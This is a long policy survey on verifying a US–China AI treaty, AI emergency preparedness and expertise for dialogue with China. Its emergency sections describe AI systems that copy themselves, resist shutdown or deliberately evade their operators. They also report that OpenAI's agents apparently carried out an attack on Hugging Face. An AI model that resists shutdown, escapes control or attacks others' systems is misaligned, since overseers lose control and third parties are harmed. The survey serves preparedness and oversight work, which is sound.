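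Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find afterwards. A chip register records each one when it leaves the production line and whenever it moves. The supply chain suits this because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could confirm the register by counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart think this probably needs better chip security, since anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

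A new register would not cover the chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry and has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Our run needs 0.3% of that million. Even a very good register would leave room for cheating. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of a proposed US–China regime, puts chip tracking at 98.5%. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips went untracked, that would be about 300,000 chips, enough for more than 90 such runs. Many would be scattered in small lots, which makes them harder to use together but also harder to find.

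Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals concentrate on monitoring declared sites and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. They still do not recommend moving researchers to that problem, because progress on it may be slower than on the other two. With a complete register, verifiers would also need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began.

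### Watching the declared chips

Cheating may not require a hidden site. In a declared data centre with 100,000 chips, our example training run would use 3.2% of the capacity over 90 days. If the verifier can account for the centre's work only to within 5%, someone could train the forbidden model there without being detected.

Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, in which inspectors arrive at short notice and take sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. An ordinary visit can establish that 100,000 chips are in a building, but it reveals little about how they have been used.

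Verifiers could use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. The operator declares every job, the verifier confirms a sample, and sensors estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs don't add up to that total, some work is missing from the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, using sensors from the engineering company Amodo Design. These measurements are useful, but they are far from a test in a hall with thousands of chips and an operator trying to fool the sensors. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying work by power use will be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to hide it, though temporary access to the operator's code would help.

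Network taps would give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that passes, producing short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some records at random. The operator supplies the originals to a secure facility, where computers compare them with the fingerprints and check whether the work complied with the rules.

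Each side worries that the other has tampered with the computers in that facility. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests using three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three sets repeat the same calculation, and no result is released until the three have been compared. Nuclear inspection has a precedent for this kind of privacy in a system called CIVET, which analyses detector data from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed, so they learn nothing about its design.

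Random checks can deter cheating without covering every record. If an operator falsifies 1% of its records and the verifier checks 300 at random, the verifier has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false record. Because so few records need checking, slow methods become practical, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia chip to prove one pass of text through a mid-sized language model. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 67 hours, which is tolerable for an audit, though a frontier model would take longer.

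Much of this has been proposed but not built. Rerunning a job has to give exactly the same output as the original, including the rounding errors, and Cankaya's software for exact reruns is a proof of concept. The parties would also need a way to tell cheating from malfunction. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day, so if malfunctions caused one check in a million to fail, officials would have several possible treaty violations to investigate every day.

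Researchers also disagree about how much detail verifiers need. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that verifiers could check today or soon, such as the amount of compute and how much of it goes to training. Cankaya argues that checking such totals won't catch a determined cheat and wants evidence of each computing job. The detail needed depends on the rule, since totals may be enough to enforce a limit on very large training runs, but verifiers couldn't use them to tell whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

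### Asking people

A secret AI project needs staff, who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence work. The other three are network taps, sensors, and security features built into chips. They think the layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, while a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until research advances much further. But nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work against a state. It depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

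People matter even more if an agreement restricts research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.4 kW each, eight chips draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as four or five electric kettles, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes many more chips, so a research ban would be easier to verify later in a project.

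Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Some have good precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this power. Other ideas look weaker or more troubling. The CIA and NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Monitoring software on researchers' computers would be a serious intrusion, even if other software analysed most of the data.

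These methods depend on there not being too many people to watch. Scher roughly estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, with a range from thousands to tens of millions. If AI systems take over most of the research, which Scher thinks could happen within several years, verifiers will have fewer people to interview but many more copies of software to find.

### Who would do the inspecting?

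Arms-control agencies have decades of experience with inspections, and a few of their specialists have begun to look at AI. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University held a two-day research sprint for about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. *Trust but Quantify*, a paper from the sprint by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, has the highest score, 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82 because its members never agreed on a verification protocol.

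The exact scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but the gap is large enough to remain under somewhat different weights. Treaties on high-risk weapons score only about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had a reason to demand strict checks and the ability to carry them out. An AI treaty between the United States and China would also have two main parties, but they may be less evenly matched. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

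Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely mainly on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because deep access to AI systems is harder to arrange and justify. These methods would not be enough to verify the November 2025 draft, which gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first. Verification would require either much more favourable politics or a less ambitious agreement.

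*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods with possible equivalents for AI. It rates detailed inventories of data-centre hardware low on feasibility because no verification body exists that could demand them. It gives a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping records, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. An analyst at the nuclear agency may spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining the corresponding system. A small charity could afford to maintain such a database, although the database would not catch a competent secret project.

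A full inspectorate would need far more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If an AI treaty covered 100 large data centres and kept one inspector on duty at each around the clock, it would need about 420 people, at the hotline's 4.2 people per post. With one inspector from each side, it would need 840, which is more than the roughly 500 people in the 2025 count of everyone doing non-technical work on existential risks from AI. Most of those 500 have no inspection experience.

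Keeping inspectors would be another problem. AMC Insights proposes a new organisation partly modelled on the chemical-weapons inspectorate in The Hague, but warns that the inspectorate's seven-year limit on employment already drives experts away. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas rules for AI would need constant revision, so inspectors would need continual retraining.

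### Who does the work now?

At least seven papers on verifying AI agreements came out in 2026, but the same people wrote many of them, so the number of papers overstates how many people have joined the field. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of four of the works discussed here, including the Oxford Martin study. Cankaya, now also at MIRI, wrote the network-tap paper with people from the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, the nonprofit SaferAI and several other organizations.

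The best evidence on how many people work on verification is Cankaya's report on a workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. About 40 people attended, including independent researchers and representatives of companies, think tanks and universities. Cankaya still calls the field "tiny" and says it lacks talent and money. Cankaya was recruiting for the field at the time, which is a reason for some caution. But the workshop was meant to bring the field together and drew about 40 people, so there are probably not hundreds more working full-time elsewhere, at least in public.

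Fewer still build equipment. Amodo Design supplies sensors and has run early tests of a way to wipe a computer's memory and let an outsider confirm the wipe. It advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for a specialist in AI hardware security and verification. The board also listed a verification lead at the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. The lead would turn ideas into prototypes across cybersecurity, AI infrastructure, cryptography and hardware, manage engineers, and explain the technical choices to policymakers. An organisation that could easily hire specialists would probably have advertised these as separate jobs.

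The people Cankaya says the field lacks include hardware-security experts, data-centre network engineers, cryptographers and veterans of arms-control inspections. People with the technical skills can usually earn more in industry, and inspectors with treaty experience may have no obvious employer. The workshop participants also concluded that mainland China has essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. This matters because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust equipment that only Americans and Europeans have examined.

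It is hard to identify a government team working on verification. The Oxford Martin study lists 27 authors from more than twenty institutions, none of which is a government department or an AI safety institute. Baker and colleagues name safety institutes and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as examples of possible funders. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, recommends that the US government prepare verification measures through its dialogue with China, which suggests that the work has not gone far. These sources would not reveal classified teams, but the other side has to trust the equipment used to verify a treaty, and a secret team can't establish that trust alone.

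The Oxford Martin study's standard is a few years of serious effort to build and install equipment, and verification has too few people to meet it. The shortage is worse among people who can build, attack and repair a device than among theorists.

### Is it too early?

The main objection is that nobody is about to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their November 2025 draft does not exist. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the two governments should limit their talks to a modest exchange of technical practices rather than seek an arms-control deal. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right about what is achievable, there may be no agreement to verify for years.

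Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that verification leaves the hardest questions open: who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military. Terms generous enough for Beijing may be unacceptable to Washington. A treaty would also need some way to end. Finke found that none of several past agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose.

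The usual reply is that politics can change faster than engineers can build. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant monitoring device for existing chips in just under two years, and Plan A allows one to two years for its verification technology. If a frightening accident made leaders want an agreement sooner, they would have to use whatever technology was ready.

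Supporters also argue that verification can help create political will. Harack and colleagues say that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The Uppsala scores fit the opposite explanation at least as well, that rivals agreed to strict checks because they already wanted a deal. Participants at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much difference working equipment would make.

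This uncertainty is a good reason not to recruit 840 inspectors yet. It is a much weaker reason not to pay a few dozen engineers to build and test prototypes, particularly as Scher and Thiergart note that many of the same methods would help governments enforce domestic rules. The prototypes would need hostile testing because, as Baker and colleagues warn, badly designed verification could leak secrets and concentrate power. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that more teams build competing designs and that a red team, a group that tries to defeat them, control the tests and be required to publish the failures. Amodo makes the equipment and would benefit from a larger market for it, but its proposal would also let outsiders test its own products and publish their failures.

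## Who would respond to an AI emergency?

A government may have to deal with an AI emergency at a few hours' notice, even if it never signs an AI treaty. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, defines an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system. Its examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, a system that copies itself and resists shutdown, and AI agents that interact in unforeseen ways.

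Most misbehaving models are not emergencies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent; human extinction is an example. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition officials will raise false alarms or miss early warnings. Emergency plans matter most for bounded loss of control, because a company can usually handle a deviation alone and nobody could respond to human extinction.

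### Detection

The developer would probably be the first to notice an AI emergency. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depends on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking. Anyone can modify an open-source model without the developer seeing the changes.

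Governments have done little to change this. The US government is considering how to check companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, and the EU expects developers to keep evaluating theirs after release. China's official guidelines recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time. Australia is the most exposed of the five because many plausible incidents would involve models, companies and data centres abroad, and its officials would depend on a foreign company or government to warn them.

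### Reporting

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the reporting rules in several jurisdictions. The strictest deadlines in the EU and the United States are these:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
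| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Incident reports go to the European AI Office. China also requires incident reporting. In Britain, developers would most likely report incidents informally through the AI Security Institute, because institutes of this kind already encourage developers to talk to government, according to Chatham House. The Strategist reported in February 2026 that Australia's critical infrastructure law did not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

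The US federal government is still building its system. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will set up a way for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

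An incident report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe that reporting laws depend on a government being able to work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but that none of the laws specifies these tasks.

### Who takes charge

Somebody first has to decide that an incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

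In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Michael. All four have other full-time jobs. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement did not indicate what authority the group has. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that part of the group's task is to recommend how the government could respond better, including under its existing powers. The group adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, so its recommendations are due in mid-February 2027.

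Britain has good systems for handling national emergencies but has not decided who would use them in an AI emergency. The national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, and the UK risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a sudden one. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the only current route for planning for a sudden AI emergency is the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests whether the government can perform 23 response functions. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment with help from the Government Office for Science. No body is responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments.

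The European AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while civil protection is mainly the responsibility of EU member states. If a faulty model caused a blackout in Spain, Spanish officials would handle the blackout while the AI Office dealt with the developer.

China has the most developed written plans for an AI emergency. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response, and recovery. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. In February 2026, The Strategist described China as the only country with a national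 plan for an AI crisis.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They find that Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk while a model is being built remain underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to adopt frontier safety policies, which commit a company in advance to particular safeguards if its model becomes dangerously capable. They compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would strengthen the first two phases but do less to help officials once an emergency has begun.

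Australia's crisis framework designates a leader for each type of hazard. For a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. AI had no category of its own in February 2026, although the government had promised in its National AI Plan to examine how AI harms fit into the framework.

### Containment

Operators can make an AI system easier to contain before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where the system works, what it could affect from there, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that schedules meetings doesn't need to rent servers, and without that permission it will have more trouble copying itself. Stix and colleagues focus on these external factors because researchers still know too little about which abilities and tendencies in a model lead to loss of control.

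Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers what to do if such precautions fail, and distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately evades control. In an accident, such as trading agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading after a sudden fall may be enough. A system evading control will adapt to whatever people do, so officials need a planned escalation that they authorise step by step. They might first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut the power.

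Gruetzemacher wants responders who have contained such a system to eliminate the threat before they lift any restrictions, because a dormant copy left on a forgotten server could restart the incident when the network is restored.

Gruetzemacher's framework omits detection and verification. This is a serious limitation because officials need to know which kind of incident has occurred to choose between a circuit-breaker and an escalation. An official might reset the system after an hour if they mistake an adversary for an accident, or black out a city if they mistake a software fault for an adversary.

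It is also unclear who could order these measures. On 20 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, but *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as voluntary. Proposals in California and Congress would allow emergency shutdowns. None had become law by 23 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is better suited to a dangerous product than to a system already copying itself between servers.

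China has shown that it can restrict AI software quickly, at least among users the state controls. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Telling a state-owned bank to stop using a program is much easier than finding every copy of a program that evades detection.

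Britain and Australia may have to seek help from abroad. Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are on its own territory. The Strategist suggests that Australian officials decide in advance who may authorise each emergency measure, and work out what else would stop working if they restricted an AI system that essential services rely on.

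### Telling the public and other governments

The first public explanation of an AI emergency may be wrong, and rival explanations will circulate while experts are still investigating. Chatham House gives the example of COVID-19, whose disputed origins fed conspiracy theories and made it harder to build a better response for next time. It recommends that allied governments investigate together, agree on the cause where they can, and rehearse what they would tell the public.

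None of the five jurisdictions has an obvious spokesperson for AI emergencies. The Super Intelligence Force comes closest because it handles the US government's dealings with consumers, infrastructure operators and AI companies. In Britain the National Cyber Security Centre has a central role in cyber crises, and in Australia the cybersecurity minister would presumably speak if the incident counted as a cyber one. The EU sets deadlines for reporting to officials, who must then decide what to tell everyone else. For China, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies report incidents to the authorities "and/or the public", so the public might not be told.

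Contacts between governments are strongest among close allies. In May 2026, CISA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents, so their staff already know one another (CISA, 2026). Chatham House proposes that the international network of AI safety institutes host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence. Rivals have much less to build on, apart from the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

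Diplomats can also draft an agreement before there is any political will to sign it. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, under which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so negotiators could move quickly when the politics changed. A draft AI agreement would need to fix its scope, main duties and wording in advance, but let governments choose the parts that fit the crisis and use existing bodies for enforcement. Diplomats could leave the hardest questions, including how to share the costs, until later.

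The precedent is encouraging but not very close. The Kigali Amendment amended the Montreal Protocol, which had been working for decades, and AI has no such treaty to amend. Still, a draft costs little compared with the inspectorate a treaty might eventually need, and ministers would not have to write their first version during the emergency.

### Recovery

Recovery could take far longer than the emergency. If officials stop a rogue system by cutting the power, they must then restore hospitals, food supplies and payments. Gruetzemacher argues for investing beforehand in backup power and supplies of food and medicine, because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the country can survive it. These investments would also help after a storm or a war, so they are easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will ever get out of control.

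Responsibility for recovery mostly follows existing arrangements: national governments in the EU, the Cabinet Office's resilience system in Britain, and the general crisis framework in Australia. The US agencies' ten voluntary practices also cover recovery. China makes recovery a separate phase. Zhang and colleagues recommend using it for investigations that look for causes rather than culprits, followed by regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses. If people fear punishment, they have good reason to hide the mistakes that others most need to know about.

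### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them that day. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published their reports on 26 August.

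The victim therefore told the public about the attack four days before the company responsible identified its own role. Each company had the authority to act on its own systems without a government order. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, so they would have had seven days to do something worse if they had continued.

Faster reporting might not have helped. If a developer's reporting deadline starts when it learns of its involvement, OpenAI's would have started on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. The outside reports offered useful lessons, but they appeared 46 days after the attack began.

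The delay was longer in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September, so someone outside the government knew first. Australia already had a minister and a department responsible for cyber incidents, but their authority was of little use until they knew about the incident. A rule like New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the part of the delay after whoever was responsible for reporting knew what had happened.

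These cases are weak evidence about how governments would handle a catastrophe, since neither required a minister to shut down a data centre or cut off a city's power. But they do show that a country with a clear chain of command can still respond late.

### Planning by function

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking threats according to likelihood and impact. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, spread before people had symptoms. With capability-based planning, governments don't have to guess which disaster comes next. Planners collect many different scenarios, list the functions each response would need, and check which ones the government lacks.

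Suppose a government considers three scenarios: thieves steal a powerful model, an agent copies itself onto rented servers, and a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a pathogen. A contact at the developer who answers the phone at night would help in all three. The legal power to make a cloud company cut off a customer would help in the first two, and a vaccine stockpile would help only in the third. If the government has only the stockpile, it should arrange the contact first and the legal power second, and it can settle on this order without deciding which scenario is most likely.

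Mengesha and colleagues systematically assess capabilities for responding to AI emergencies. They cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and choose scenarios within each class that differ as much as possible. They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

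So far they have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they did the rating themselves. All but one of the 13 would need preparation. Governments could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats, where institutions already exist, than to loss of control or a seizure of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be only 28% (0.9^12).

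The ranking of capabilities depends on what planners count. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried, so they recommend fixing coordination first, starting with naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%. A government that followed only the first ranking could improve its coordination and still be unable to stop a crisis.

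These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The method is still useful, and completing the full table would not take many people. It has 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations. If three experts spent five minutes on each, the work would take 455 hours, or about eleven weeks for one full-time person. Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five with no direct funding, stopped at 13 capabilities because they ran out of person-hours.

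### The missing staff

The shortage of duty officers is the easiest to measure. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes at least five people, so one desk in each of the five jurisdictions would need at least 25. These officers would have to know whom to contact at any hour and be able to tell a worrying report from a confused one.

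Exercise designers need to know both how AI systems fail and how ministries make decisions. In 2026, the UK brought in a red team for the first time to challenge its National Capabilities Assessment, and Australia has a national exercise programme that could include AI. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) states that few organisations are prepared for AI failures.

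AI companies also rehearse, partly for the political backlash that would follow a catastrophe. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that executives at several companies are preparing for this backlash, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This may help Congress write better laws after a disaster, but it won't help anyone find a rogue agent while the emergency is happening.

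Lawyers have to find out which emergency powers already apply to AI and draft the ones that are missing. Many American state laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that their definitions are broad enough for a governor to use them against AI before any real emergency. It recommends objective triggers and limits on scope and duration. Pennsylvania, for instance, caps emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. New laws have to allow a quick shutdown without giving officials a pretext to keep the powers afterwards, which is also a concern in preventing coups.

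Liaison officers would connect the government with developers, data-centre operators and foreign agencies. According to The Strategist, most of these organisations don't know Australia's emergency system and should meet the officials who run it before a crisis. Chatham House's case studies of the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 suggest that this is unusual. Mengesha and colleagues conclude from them that governments built their response networks during the crises rather than before.

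Nobody has counted how many people do these four jobs for AI, and some may work in secret, so the evidence of a shortage is indirect. It is strongest for coordination, since the UK has named no one as responsible for the planning and the United States gave the task to four officials who already had other jobs. Emergency response looks understaffed in most of the five jurisdictions if the standard is one desk that can receive a warning at any hour and reach someone with authority to act on it. China may be the exception because it has a written plan, but the plan doesn't show that anyone is on duty.

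### Would the ordinary crisis agencies be enough?

The head of a civil-protection agency might reasonably doubt that AI needs separate arrangements. Her staff already know how to run a control room, call in the army and keep hospitals open, and they get practice from real disasters every year. A separate AI unit might spend years waiting for an emergency that never happens. If one did happen, the two organisations would waste the first hours arguing about who was in charge.

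The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues partly supports her, since existing institutions could improvise much of the response to AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats. The two incidents of 2026 also partly support her. Both involved access to someone else's computer systems, which cyber agencies normally handle, and the problem was that people learned of it late. A separate AI crisis plan would not have fixed this unless it also improved detection or reporting.

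The Strategist argues that other AI incidents don't fit the cyber category. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen, nobody has broken into anything and every computer is working normally. Officials who treat this as a cyber incident may call in the wrong experts and follow the wrong instructions. They could make the same mistake with a model that evades its operator, because the danger comes from what the model does rather than from a break-in.

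The reply justifies adding specialists and legal powers, but not necessarily a new agency. The civil-protection chief could keep her control room and add an AI duty desk, a lawyer who knows which data centres she can legally shut down, and a liaison officer with the developers' out-of-hours phone numbers. This would cost perhaps seven salaries, and a minister would still have to give her responsibility for the data centres.

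## Who can talk to Chinese policymakers about catastrophic AI risk?

An AI emergency can start in one country and do its damage in another, so the people who work on the new US–China channel for AI incidents will need an unusual combination of skills. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. The duty officer in Washington has to explain this in professional Chinese, understand AI well enough to say whether the agent is still running, and know which Chinese agency can act on the warning. The official who answers also has to trust her, because an accidental break-in looks much like a deliberate attack that the US is passing off as an accident.

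Translation alone isn't enough, because the two governments use different names for the subject. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and it calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. In Chinese they are called the China–US AI Dialogue, as in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the business news outlet Caixin. Translated literally, the American name suggests talks about machines far cleverer than people, which would leave out most AI incidents so far. The Chinese word *anquan* can also cause confusion because it means both safety and security. Two delegations can agree that AI *anquan* is vital while one is thinking of runaway agents and the other of banned content.

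### Who knows and who decides

In both capitals, the people who understand frontier models best seldom have the power to decide anything about them. The term for this in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, is the "expertise-authority gap". These are some of the bodies it covers:

| Body | Expertise on frontier models | Authority |
|---|---|---|
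| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Knows more about testing them than any other part of the US government | Cannot block a release; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US Treasury | Little, since AI is not its usual field | Leads the talks with China and is close to the president |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Is building the capacity to test them | Has no formal power to negotiate |
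| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Works mainly on content, data and algorithms | Clears generative AI services through a registration system |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Relies on outside experts | Represents China but cannot direct the stronger ministries |
| China's National Development and Reform Commission | Works on data centres and industrial policy rather than model safety | Plans and coordinates investment |

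The Chinese officials with the most influence may never attend the talks. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits above the CAC in the party hierarchy, so Asia Society expects warnings from that agency to reach the top quickly. The foreign ministry has less influence. If a foreigner persuades one of its diplomats, that diplomat must still persuade the planners, the security services and the army. Knowing how the party and state work therefore matters as much as knowing the language.

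Chinese specialists have a similar problem with Washington. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. CAISI remains the obvious technical partner for China, but a Chinese researcher could reasonably wonder who will be working there next year.

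China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a government agency. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua University institute on international AI governance, and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. If CAISI wanted to compare test results with a Chinese counterpart, someone would first have to choose which member would fill that role. Asia Society hopes the official dialogue will force China to concentrate testing in a few members and give them more power.

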